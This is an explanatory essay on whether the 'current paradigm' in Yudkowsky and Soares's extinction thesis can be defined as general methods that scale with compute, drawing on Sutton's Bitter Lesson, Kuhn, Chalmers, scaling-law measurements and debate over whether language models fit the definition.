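# Defining the AI Paradigm as General Methods That Scale with Computation, and What This Does to Extinction Arguments

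## What do "the bitter lesson" and "the current paradigm" mean?

People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) often use "the current paradigm" to mean, loosely, how the leading laboratories build AI systems now. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, argue that an AI system far more capable than humans would kill all of us if anyone built it with methods resembling today's. How much this argument covers depends on which methods count as resembling today's. One possible answer draws on "The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding the outcomes of its own actions). On this answer, the paradigm includes every general method whose results keep improving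 as more computation becomes available, whatever the design of the system.

### Sutton's essay

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Engineers usually measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) looked back over seventy years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". A general method is a procedure that can be applied to many problems without building in knowledge of each one. The alternative is a program that contains experts' knowledge of a particular subject, such as chess openings or the human vocal tract.

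Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. He generalises Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every couple of years, to say that the cost of a unit of computation keeps falling exponentially. Most researchers, he argues, work as though the compute available to them were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge would be nearly the only way to improve a program. But much more compute becomes available within a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, and methods that can use it then overtake those that cannot. A team could in principle pursue both approaches, but in practice they compete for the same working hours, and hand-built knowledge tends to complicate a program until it can no longer make good use of extra compute.

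Sutton bases the lesson on four historical observations. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems. This always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying. In the long run, however, progress from this approach levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold back further progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from people who took the opposite approach and scaled up computation. The lesson is "bitter" because many specialists disliked the approach that won. Sutton supports these observations with a handful of case histories and no measurements, so they are historical generalisations that a reader can dispute case by case.

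Sutton's essay centers on search and learning, the two methods that he says "seem to scale arbitrarily", meaning that they seem to keep improving however much compute becomes available. Search means finding a good action or solution by generating many candidates and comparing them. Learning means adjusting a system's internal parameters from data or experience so that it performs better. Both can use large amounts of compute because a search can examine more candidates or look further ahead, and a learning system can process more examples or adjust more parameters.

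### Computer chess, and what it supports

Sutton's first case is chess. A chess program that relies on search lists its possible moves, then the opponent's possible replies, then its own replies to those, and so on to some depth. It scores the positions at the end of each line with a formula, called the evaluation function, and picks the move that leads to the best score if the opponent plays the strongest replies. Each further step of depth multiplies the number of positions, so speed matters a great deal. Many researchers hoped to reduce the amount of search needed by giving programs a human player's understanding of the game's structure.

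The engineers behind IBM's Deep Blue put their early effort into speed. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) recalls that one of his original aims for Deep Thought, a predecessor of Deep Blue, was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle, an older chess computer, ran about a thousand times faster. The Deep Blue that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games in 1997 contained 480 custom chess chips and evaluated roughly 200 million positions a second. By Sutton's account, most computer-chess researchers took the result badly, objecting that brute force was not a general strategy and that people do not play chess that way. He finds the same pattern in Go some twenty years later, in speech recognition from the 1970s onwards, and in computer vision, where neural networks displaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

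Deep Blue also relied on human chess knowledge, which complicates this account. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who were all on the Deep Blue team, attribute its victory to several factors, including its search chip, massively parallel hardware, complex evaluation function and database of grandmaster games. In his notes on Sutton's essay, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen emphasizes the role of expert knowledge and therefore classes Deep Blue as a hybrid of massive search and deep expertise. The evaluation function drew on roughly 8,000 features of a position, many of which came from expert knowledge. For example, a rook is normally blocked by a pawn of its own side in front of it, but if that pawn might capture an enemy pawn and so leave the file, Deep Blue gave the rook about half the value of an open file. That adjustment was critical in the second game of the 1997 match.

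A purer example came two decades later with DeepMind's AlphaZero, which was given only the rules of chess, Go and shogi and learned by playing against itself. Nielsen guesses, though he admits he has no evidence, that AlphaZero's approach would have lost heavily to Deep Blue on 1997 computers. If so, chess supports Sutton over twenty years, but not in 1997, the moment he picked. Nielsen's main complaint is that the word "ultimately" specifies no time scale, so the lesson gives little guidance to someone choosing a method for the next five or ten years.

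Nielsen also questions the choice of cases. Nobody trains a neural network to serve as an operating system or a pocket calculator, and in integer factorisation (splitting a whole number into its prime factors) mathematical insight has brought larger gains than Moore's law. He suspects that excluding these examples as not AI problems amounts to defining AI as whatever hand-written methods do badly.

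Neither complaint refutes the essay, but Deep Blue illustrates a difficulty with taking a definition from it. Whether a system comes from "general methods" can be a matter of degree. Deep Blue combined search, which is a general method, with an evaluation function that largely was not.

Sutton's essay advises researchers on where to put their effort. He argues that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should stop writing those contents in by hand and build only the "meta-methods" that can find and capture them. He does not define a paradigm or discuss superintelligence, loss of control or extinction. The essay's claims do not imply that advanced AI would be dangerous, and rejecting them would not rule out danger from clever hand-written programs.

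### Kuhn's notion of a paradigm

Kuhn (1962) popularised the word "paradigm" in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, a study of how the natural sciences change. He used it for scientific achievements that a whole community recognises and that give the community, for a time, model problems and solutions. Such an achievement has to be impressive enough to draw people away from competing schools and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of work.

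Kuhn illustrates the idea of a paradigm with early research on electricity. In the first half of the eighteenth century, almost every important experimenter had a different view of what electricity was. Some who thought it was a fluid had the idea of bottling it, which led to the Leyden jar, a device that stores electric charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of how the jar worked won more people over to his theory than any other argument did. Researchers then stopped debating fundamentals and turned to narrower, more exact problems. Kuhn called such work "normal science" and the replacement of one paradigm by another a "scientific revolution".

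Margaret Masterman, a sympathetic reader, counted at least twenty-two different uses of "paradigm" in the book. In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn attributed most of these to inconsistencies of style, but he conceded that two quite different meanings remained. In the narrow sense, a paradigm is an exemplar, a concrete solved problem that later researchers take as their model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, an exemplar suggests new puzzles and ways of approaching them, and sets the standard by which scientists judge a proposed solution. In the wide sense, a paradigm is everything that members of a scientific community share, including their beliefs, values and techniques. Kuhn renamed this the "disciplinary matrix". He later regretted letting the word spread from models to "the whole bloody tradition", as Kindi quotes him in *Kuhn's Paradigms*.

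People in AI use the word "paradigm" in both senses and seldom say which they mean. In StationLM's *LLMs in 2026*, a podcast, a speaker calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards a "new paradigm". This training technique rewards a language model for answers that a program can check. It is close to an exemplar, a particular success that other developers copy. Someone who asks whether the current paradigm will lead to superintelligence usually means something wider and nearer to the disciplinary matrix, such as the shared practice of training large neural networks on a great deal of data and expecting more compute to make them better. Arguments about extinction mostly concern the paradigm in this wider sense.

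Even so, the fit with Kuhn is loose. A guide from the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he was describing natural sciences such as physics and chemistry, whereas much AI research is engineering. A deeper difference is that a paradigm, for Kuhn, belongs to a group of practitioners, and a historian discovers it by studying how they work. A definition in terms of compute identifies methods by a property they have. It would include a method nobody has yet tried, as long as the method was general and kept improving with compute, whereas no paradigm in Kuhn's sense could include an untried method.

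### The wording of the book's thesis

Yudkowsky and Soares use the word "techniques". They claim that if anyone "builds an artificial superintelligence using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything remotely like the present understanding of AI, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". A superintelligence is an AI system that exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. Kraus (2025) notes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that their worry is about such hypothetical systems, not existing ones.

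The thesis therefore has two conditions, one about techniques and one about understanding. The book's title omits both. A sympathetic *Book Review* on the forum LessWrong restores them in square brackets, and its writer would add "probably" before "dies". The thesis does not cover a superintelligence built by quite different means.

The condition about techniques is there because Yudkowsky and Soares trace much of the danger to our ignorance of how today's AI systems will behave. They hold that these systems are "grown, not crafted", and AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains how. Training starts from billions of random numbers, called weights, which determine how the system turns an input into an output. An automated process nudges each weight slightly, according to whether it made the right answer more or less likely, and repeats this billions of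 times. The outputs become intelligent, but nobody can work out from the finished weights how the system will behave. Any account of "current techniques" that suits their argument therefore has to include whatever produces this ignorance.

On a narrow reading, "current techniques" means one specific recipe for building an AI system. The obvious candidate is the recipe for today's language models, which is to take a transformer (the neural-network design most of them use), pretrain it to predict human-written text, and then train it further by reinforcement learning. A hostile *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on the Effective Altruism Forum seems to read the thesis roughly this way, since its writer expected a book with such a thesis to explain modern AI systems and complained of a "completely abstract argument" instead.

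The narrow reading is definite, but it may leave the thesis with nothing to apply to. In *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale, but Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that scaling up language models will not come close to producing superintelligence, which he thinks is many key innovations away. If he is right, and "current techniques" means the language-model recipe, nobody will ever meet the condition, so the thesis could be true and still give no one a reason to worry. A laboratory could also fall outside the thesis by replacing the transformer with another design. The words "anything remotely like" seem meant to prevent this, but they do not specify how a new technique must resemble the old ones.

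The compute definition fills that gap by identifying the AI paradigm with general methods whose results keep improving as available compute grows. A laboratory that replaced the transformer with another scalable design would remain inside the paradigm, and so would one that gave up human-written text and trained its systems on experience alone. A program whose designers had written and understood every part would normally fall outside. The definition is also related to the worry about grown systems, because developers who follow Sutton's advice build a procedure for finding knowledge and end up with contents they did not write. That connection makes the definition attractive to someone who finds the book persuasive, but it does not by itself show that such systems would kill anyone. The definition also addresses only the book's condition about techniques. If researchers kept the same scalable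 methods but came to understand the resulting systems far better than they do now, the book's second condition would no longer hold.

The broad reading raises the questions of which possible AI systems the argument covers and whether any observation people could make in practice would count against it. If nearly every plausible route to superintelligence uses methods that improve with compute, the thesis becomes a claim about nearly all advanced AI, and it needs reasons that hold for all of it. A claim that one recipe is dangerous can be tested by observing how systems built with that recipe behave. But when the claim covers every general method that scales, its defenders can dismiss a reassuring result from any one system as a peculiarity of that system. The decisive experiment would be to build a superintelligence and see what happens, which nobody could safely do.

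## What exactly does it mean for a method to scale with computation?

The compute definition depends on the phrase "keep improving as available compute grows". This could mean that a method gets a little better with every increase in compute, that it approaches the best possible performance, or that it eventually outperforms every method built on human knowledge. A method can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

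Write E(C) for the lowest error that a method reaches on some task with an amount of compute C. The error might be the share of questions a system answers wrongly. For a language model it is usually the loss, a score that is higher the worse the model predicts the next piece of text. Measured error often fits a simple formula:

E(C) = F + A·C^(−b)

Here F is the floor, the error that remains however much compute the method uses. A is the rest of the error at C = 1, and the exponent b determines how quickly extra compute reduces it. With b = 0.2, halving the error above the floor takes 32 times as much compute, because 2^(1/0.2) = 2^5 = 32. Researchers call a formula like this a scaling law when it is fitted to real systems.

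The improvement claim is that error falls whenever compute rises, so that E(C′) < E(C) for every C′ greater than C. The no-floor claim is that error falls all the way to the lowest level the task permits. That level is zero for arithmetic but above zero for predicting text, because even a perfect predictor could not determine which of several sensible words comes next. The overtaking claim is that for any rival method that relies on human knowledge, there is some amount of compute beyond which the general method always has the lower error.

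Sutton comes close to the no-floor claim when he writes that search and learning "seem to scale arbitrarily", and his historical lesson is the overtaking claim. The compute definition, as worded, requires only improvement. But *Scaling*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI safety, describes research from 2023 in which performance sometimes stalled for a while, or got worse before it got better. The improvement claim is therefore best read as a claim about the trend over a wide range of compute.

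### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Engineers have hand-built a system whose error is 0.10 + 0.10·C^(−0.5), and a general learning method has error 0.40·C^(−0.2). C is the available compute as a multiple of today's budget, and it doubles every two years. The last column of the table shows the case where the general method's error cannot fall below 0.12.

| Compute (C) | Years from now | Hand-built system | General method | General method with a floor |
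|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 10 | 7 | 0.132 | 0.252 | 0.297 |
| 100 | 13 | 0.110 | 0.159 | 0.231 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.103 | 0.100 | 0.190 |
| 100,000 | 33 | 0.100 | 0.040 | 0.148 |

Today the hand-built system makes half as many errors. The curves cross at about C = 870, which is nearly ten doublings or about 20 years away. By C = 100,000 the hand-built system's error has leveled off at about 0.10, and the general method's has fallen to 0.04.

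The version with a floor has error 0.12 + 0.28·C^(−0.2), so it also starts at 0.40. It improves with every increase in compute but never overtakes the hand-built system. Up to C = 25, its error is at least 0.26, while the hand-built system's error never exceeds 0.20. Beyond C = 25, the hand-built system's error is below 0.12, a level the general method cannot reach with any amount of compute.

A general method with a floor can still overtake a hand-built one. If the general method's floor were 0.05, it would do so at a C of about 15,500, after about 28 years. A method with no floor could also fail to overtake a hand-built method that had no floor either and improved faster. Sutton's lesson therefore depends as much on his claim that hand-built methods level off as on anything about search and learning.

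The timing is very sensitive to the exponent. If the exponent were 0.3 instead of 0.2, the original general method would overtake after about 12 years, and if it were 0.1, after about 40 years. A single measurement at C = 1 would not distinguish these cases. The example illustrates Nielsen's complaint that "ultimately" specifies no time scale.

The hand-built system also satisfies the improvement claim, since its error falls a little with every increase in compute. If the compute definition requires no more than improvement, only the word "general" excludes this system.

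### Weak and strong methods

Long before Sutton's essay, AI researchers called general methods "weak". From the late 1960s, Allen Newell, one of the founders of the field, and others contrasted weak methods, which need little knowledge of the problem, with "strong" methods, which exploit the structure of one kind of problem. Weak methods include generate-and-test, which produces candidates and checks each in turn, and hill climbing, which repeatedly makes small changes that improve the current candidate. The quadratic formula is a strong method that solves any quadratic equation directly but is no use for anything else. On this view, methods lose power as they become more general, which was one reason to build expert systems, programs that contained many rules taken from human specialists.

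That trade-off compares methods at a single value of C, and the strong method wins at C = 1 in the example. Sutton's claim is about how their performance changes as C grows. But a method can be weak in Newell's sense and still gain very little from compute. Suppose someone uses generate-and-test to open a combination lock. Each extra digit multiplies the number of combinations by ten, so if compute doubles every two years, the method can handle one more digit about every seven years. The method is general and keeps improving, but nobody would expect it to lead to superintelligence.

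### Chalmers's extendible methods

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers proposed something closer to the compute definition. He called a method extendible if it "can easily be improved, yielding more intelligent systems", and he used this idea to argue that human-level AI would soon lead to AI more intelligent than any human. His argument has three steps. If there is ever human-level AI, an extendible method will have produced it. Soon afterwards, we will be able to extend that method. Extending it will yield AI above the human level.

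Some ways of producing human-level intelligence fail Chalmers's test for extendibility. Biological reproduction fails because better sex would not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation, the close simulation of a brain's internal processes, is not clearly extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate emulation is no more intelligent. Chalmers thinks direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are probably extendible.

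Chalmers's property of extendibility is broader than scaling with compute because the improvement can come from any source, including a better algorithm. A hand-written program that programmers could keep improving would count as extendible, although the compute definition would normally exclude it. Chalmers had no particular reason to single out compute, because in 2010 he thought that software was the biggest bottleneck and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

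Chalmers acknowledges that once "extendible" has the meaning he gives it, the second and third steps follow immediately, and only the first needs evidence. Similarly, under the compute definition, methods in the paradigm get better with more compute by definition, so the factual question is whether a given method belongs there. An opponent of Chalmers can suppose that humans are already at or near a limit on intelligence, or on our capacity to create it, which in the terms used here is a floor just at the human level. Chalmers finds this implausible but does not rule it out.

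### What the definition leaves open

Compute can go into training a system or into running it. Deep Blue used its compute during the game, whereas a language model has used an enormous amount before anyone asks it a question. Developers can trade one for the other. As *Scaling* explains, they can train a very large model that answers directly, or a smaller one that gets similar results by working through the problem step by step.

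Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, studied the effect of the compute used to run a neural network separately from the effect of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The two usually increase together, so they passed each input through the same block of the network several times, which adds calculation but no parameters. They also proved that for suitable pairs of time budgets there is a task on which the best policy (a rule for choosing actions) within the larger budget does arbitrarily better than any policy within the smaller one. The theorem doesn't show how common such tasks are.

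Their experiments covered 31 tasks. Extra passes generally helped, and on tasks longer than those in training, the repeated block beat conventional networks with up to five times as many parameters. But on the grid and puzzle tasks, performance often peaked at five passes. In another set of tasks, extra passes helped considerably with long-horizon reasoning but only marginally with navigation. So whether a given method scales can depend on the task and the range of compute.

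The definition also leaves open whether compute has to be enough by itself or may bring more data with it. A scaling law that DeepMind researchers fitted to language models in 2022, known as Chinchilla, makes the difference visible. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give it as

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. If N and D both grow with compute, the last two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches 1.69, the part that no model could remove. Now hold D at a trillion tokens. More compute can still pay for a larger N, but the last term stays at about 0.18, so the loss cannot fall below about 1.87. The same method has no floor of its own on one reading and has one on the other. Developers of language models may run short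 of human-written text, which makes the choice important for them. It matters less for a game-playing program that produces its own data by playing against itself.

"General" is also ambiguous, because it can describe either the method or the finished system. AlphaZero's training procedure worked for chess, Go and shogi, but a copy trained on chess can only play chess. For the extinction argument, it makes sense to apply the word to the method. A superintelligence is broad by definition, so the definition of the paradigm need not require breadth as well. A chess engine can then belong to the paradigm without being considered dangerous.

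It is harder to decide how much human knowledge a method can contain and still count as general. *Scaling* distinguishes engineering that makes better use of compute, such as the transformer, from engineering that encodes knowledge of a particular problem. Sutton's computer vision example doesn't fit neatly into either category. He counts modern vision networks as a success for his lesson, though he notes that they build in convolution. Convolution makes a network look for the same patterns in every part of an image, which encodes a little knowledge about images.

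Finally, anyone applying the definition has to decide whether a method must be shown to scale or only expected to. If it must be shown, a new method doesn't qualify until someone has run the experiments, and even then its scaling is established only up to the largest amount of computation tested. If expectation is enough, the definition covers many more methods, but whether a method qualifies depends on a forecast.

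### Measuring whether gains depend on scale

Researchers compare algorithms by their compute-equivalent gain. If the old algorithm needs three times as much compute as the new one to reach the same loss, the new one has a gain of 3. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* distinguishes scale-independent improvements, which have the same gain at every level of compute, from scale-dependent ones, whose gain changes as compute grows. If both algorithms follow power laws down to the same floor, with exponent a for the old and a′ for the new, the gain is proportional to C^(1 − a/a′), where C is the old algorithm's compute. The gain is constant when the exponents are equal and grows without limit when the new exponent is larger. If the old algorithm levels off at a higher loss than the new one can reach, no amount of compute will close the gap, and the gain becomes infinite.

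Gundlach and colleagues used this approach to find out where past progress came from. Anson Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated that better algorithms made language model training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To break down a gain of that size, Gundlach's team trained families of small networks, with at most 29 million parameters, on the same web text. One family used the LSTM, a design that transformers replaced, another used modern transformers, and a third used "retro" transformers without several refinements that came after 2017. The team tuned the learning rate separately for each family, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute.

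The exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. Switching from the LSTM to the transformer therefore raised the rate of improvement considerably, and later refinements hardly changed it. On these figures, halving the reducible part of the loss takes a modern transformer about 1,700 times as much compute and an LSTM about 31,000 times as much. The transformer's advantage nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. In the experiments it grew from 7.9 times at a reducible loss of 3.4 to 29 times at 2.5.

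Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for training budgets in 2023. The switch to transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain. Balancing model size and data better, as the Chinchilla law recommends, multiplies that by 3.7, and scale-independent improvements multiply it by another 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. At 10^16 FLOP, the total might be only about 20.

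Under the compute definition, the LSTM and the transformer both belong to the paradigm, because they are general learning methods that improve with compute. The most important change of recipe in that period therefore took place within the paradigm, as someone who favours the broad reading would hope. But the measurements also suggest that scaling is a matter of degree. The definition sets no minimum rate of improvement, and exponents of 0.067 and 0.093 have very different practical consequences. The amount of compute behind notable AI models has recently grown about 4.1 times a year, according to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite. At that rate, the crossing in the invented example would take less than five years instead of 20.

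The total of 3,360 is highly sensitive to assumptions. The experiments included budgets of 10^16 and 10^17 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers about five further factors of ten. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also acknowledge that more careful tuning might make LSTMs scale better. In all these variations, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain, so this qualitative result is more reliable than the total. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* similarly cautions that relaxing some common assumptions could change some estimates in the wider literature by close to a factor of ten.

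The no-floor claim is even harder to check. Estimates of the irreducible loss vary with the text and the fitting procedure, and two teams that analysed the same DeepMind data arrived at 1.69 and 1.8. With that much uncertainty, nobody could detect a method's own floor if it were slightly above the irreducible loss. Experiments can support the improvement claim only over the range of compute they cover, not as compute grows without limit.

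*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts a conventional model, in which capability equals the quality of algorithms multiplied by training compute (A × T), with an extreme alternative, in which it equals min(A, T) × T. In the alternative, once A exceeds T, better algorithms achieve nothing until compute catches up. This fits a history in which the important advances paid off mainly at large scale. But the paper also suggests that developers may have come up with algorithms suited to large scale because they were scaling up compute. If so, today's methods scale partly because researchers were looking for methods that do, and researchers with a fixed supply of compute might have discovered other methods.

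Small experiments can mislead in either direction. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tested several changes to the transformer at about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They expected two changes to the attention mechanism, which relates each token to the others, to help only at scale. Both did harm at the smaller size, with gains of 0.67 and 0.52, where 1 means no difference. The gains rose to 0.93 and 0.96 at the larger size, so someone who had tested only the smaller model would have dropped both ideas.

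This is suggestive but weak evidence for scale-dependence, since neither gain rose above 1 and two model sizes are too few to establish a trend. The reported losses also fit badly with the ratios, because both variants reached a lower loss than the baseline at the larger size, which by the paper's own formula should mean a gain of at least 1. And the gain from combining three supposedly scale-independent improvements fell from 3.5 at the smaller size to 1.8 at the larger.

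The opposite error is to adopt something that works only at small scale. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) for the claim that removing poor text from the training data helps when compute is scarce, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter. This complicates a result in Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They trained combinations of model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, and measured performance on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of loss, because losses on different collections of text are not comparable. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data gave a gain of 12.0 and the newer model designs a gain of 3.7. Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for larger models, which have capacity to spare. They also think that better model designs helped mainly by making large amounts of compute usable, for example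 by keeping long training runs stable, and a gain measured at small scale misses most of that.

All these measurements concern pretraining. Nobody has published a comparable curve of gain against compute for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which Forethought thinks has probably produced the largest single leap in AI performance of the last few years. Forethought expects the gains to depend on scale, because a model has to succeed some of the time before training can reward it, and because small models trained this way level off far lower than large ones. It calls the evidence only suggestive. A clean experiment would be difficult, because this training comes after several other stages that also affect the result, and researchers have no agreed way to measure how well a model's learning carries over to unfamiliar tasks.

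## Do today's language models meet the definition?

Most people who talk about current AI mean large language models (LLMs), so a definition of the current paradigm should include them. Researchers disagree about whether the compute definition does, and Sutton doubts it. LLMs use enormous amounts of compute, but they learn mostly from text that people wrote, and Sutton warns in his essay against relying on human knowledge.

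### Sutton's doubts

In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Sutton that people use "The Bitter Lesson" to justify scaling up language models. Sutton replied that it is an interesting question whether these models are a case of the lesson. He said they clearly use massive computation and would scale with it "up to the limits of the Internet", but they are also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge, and they improve as people put in more. He expects systems that learn from experience to perform much better and be more scalable. If they do, language models would be another example of a method that relies on human knowledge being overtaken by a more general one.

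Sutton uses "experience" to mean a continuing stream of sensations, actions and rewards. An agent tries something, sees what happens and adjusts. Every action yields new training data, and the reward defines which actions are good. He argues that pretraining lacks both features. The model learns what a person would say in some situation, not what would happen next, and it can get more examples only if people have written more. Patel objected that a language model trained by reinforcement learning had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and so seemed to have the goal of solving problems. Sutton replied that mathematics is different because it resembles planning with known rules, whereas an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions in the physical world.

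Patel also asked why developers could not start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton agreed that nothing in principle rules this out, but said that it has always turned out badly in practice. He speculated that this is because people get locked into the approach based on human knowledge. His claim about practice rests on the same few case histories as his essay, so it justifies little more than suspicion about starting with a language model.

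A method can meet the compute definition even if a better one later replaces it. Transformers replaced the LSTM, for example, but both improve with compute. The only thing that might exclude language models is the limit Sutton mentions, where the training text runs out and extra compute stops helping.

Sutton made this limit more explicit in 2026. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a Sequoia Capital podcast with his former student, he recited a short summary of the lesson that he had posted in May. He said that researchers should not let human knowledge distract them, as it often has in AI, and should concentrate on methods that scale with computation, such as search and learning. When an interviewer suggested that he was contrasting these with methods that scale with data, Sutton corrected him: "Rather than scaling with human input." On this wording, using data that an agent gathers for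 itself does not count against a method, but using text from the internet does. Sutton concluded that language models are both a positive and a negative example of the lesson, because taking in the internet allowed them to scale enormously, but the internet is finite and holds far less than the world does.

Developers can try to get past this limit by generating artificial training data. Sutton considers this a big mistake because he and Javed hold what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any single mind, if only because it contains many other minds. Any program that generates data can therefore represent only a tiny part of the world. Javed added that people still have to decide which generated data are good. A drone could learn to navigate by echolocation from its own flights, he said, but nobody could generate suitable data for it without first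 working out how such flight is done. When an interviewer pointed out that self-driving car companies have trained their systems largely in simulation, Javed answered that engineers had to build those simulations and correct them whenever they failed to match real roads. He would rather have agents learn their own simulators and correct them from experience.

Sutton also complains that language models stop learning once people start using them, because their weights no longer change. In July 2026 he and Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. According to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*, the lab hopes eventually to run a trillion-parameter agent that keeps learning and planning on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. The lab says its methods need orders of magnitude less compute than today's. That is compatible with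 the compute definition, under which a method qualifies if its results improve with compute, however much it needs.

Sutton also argues that today's deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks, is inadequate for this purpose. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes his announcement of the lab, in which he called current methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of "a thorough reworking". The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that he had told an MIT audience in May that a conventional network that has to keep learning may forget what it knew or lose the ability to learn anything new. So a training procedure that steadily improves a network on a fixed collection of text can break down on a long stream of experience. Sutton thinks this can be fixed, but he acknowledged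 in the lecture that he had not yet demonstrated his own architecture at large scale.

### Human knowledge in the training data

The computer scientist Anna Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, distinguishes a "soft" reading of Sutton's essay, that methods that rely on human knowledge have historically lost to methods that rely on computation, from a "hard" reading, that scale is all you need. She doubts that many language researchers are committed to the hard reading, since the largest models still get facts wrong and confuse the text they are given with the instructions they should follow. She asks whether language models support even the soft reading.

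Rogers thinks today's language models may not meet the definition. Sutton warns researchers against building their own knowledge of a subject into their systems, but he does not discuss knowledge that other people have put into the training data. A developer can write no rules of grammar and still depend completely on the millions of people who wrote the text. Rogers argues that if dependence on human knowledge is a weakness in the long run, it should be a weakness here too.

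Rogers thinks readers missed this because the essay begins with chess and Go. A program can generate as many games as its developers want by playing them, the developers can choose which positions it learns from, and the information is uniform in quality. People have to write text, however, so developers must train on whatever text exists, and its quality depends on the writers' incentives. Rogers does not think generated text solves this problem, because the model that generates it depends on the same human knowledge.

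Rogers goes further and claims that scaling has increased the dependence on human knowledge. Developers now run experiments to select the training data that most improve a model's scores on chosen benchmarks. She compares this with the old practice of writing hundreds of language patterns by hand. Her most pointed example is FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI reported results on it while the company had exclusive access to the data, and Rogers infers that even OpenAI considers task-specific human knowledge the best strategy. She does not show that OpenAI trained on the problems, and her argument allows that it may only have used them to help choose other data.

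Rogers dismisses generated text too quickly for subjects in which a program can check an answer. If a model writes a thousand attempted proofs and a proof checker accepts three, those three carry information that was not available before the check, even though the model learned to write proofs from people. Developers do train language models on such verified answers. Her argument is much stronger for essays, legal opinions and conversations, which have no such checker. She concludes that a system must depend on people wherever human knowledge is a large part of what it has to model. Sutton describes the same limit, but he wants to replace human data with experience, while she wants to reward people for contributing better data.

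### Patel's reply, and two Go programs

Patel later answered Sutton in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. He accepts several of the criticisms, including that human data are hard to scale and that language models learn nothing while people use them. He also accepts that human influence continues after pretraining, because people design the tasks used for reinforcement learning. But he disagrees that there is a sharp line between imitation and experience. In his view, imitation is just reinforcement learning with very short episodes, in which the model's reward depends on how well it predicted the next token the writer used.

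Let p be the probability that the model gives to the writer's actual token. Pretraining adjusts the parameters to increase log p. A reinforcement learner that guessed one token, and got a reward of 1 for matching the writer and 0 otherwise, would have an average reward of p. The gradient of p is p times the gradient of log p, so both procedures move the parameters in the same direction for that example, but the reinforcement learning update is smaller. For a token with a probability of 0.001, its gradient is a thousand times smaller.

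This also shows why it is useful to start with imitation. If an untrained model had one chance in a billion of writing a correct proof, it would need about a billion attempts, on average, to earn its first reward. Patel argues that nobody could have trained a model from scratch by reinforcement learning to win Olympiad gold or write whole applications. Pretraining makes success common enough for rewards to have an effect. He borrows a comparison of pretraining data to fossil fuels, which will run out but which civilisation needed to get from water wheels to solar panels.

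However, the similarity between the two procedures does not remove Sutton's limit. Pretraining and learning from experience still differ in where the feedback comes from, which is what matters for scaling. In the one-token version, somebody must already have written the token that earns the reward, whereas a proof checker can keep rewarding new attempts indefinitely.

Patel's main historical evidence is two Go-playing programs. AlphaGo started from records of human games, while AlphaZero used none. Both became better than any human player, and AlphaZero was the stronger. Patel infers that human data is not necessarily harmful, but stops helping much at large enough scale. He expects that a method that starts from scratch will probably outperform the best earlier systems one day, but he sees no reason why the first superintelligence could not have begun by imitating people.

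The two programs support part of what each man says. AlphaGo began by imitating people and still became far stronger than they were, which is evidence against the idea that human data always hold a system back. AlphaZero's greater strength is what one would expect from Sutton's lesson. Sutton says he felt vindicated by the result, but that it "could have gone either way", because prior knowledge can help. The comparison is not a controlled experiment, since the programs differed in more than their starting data.

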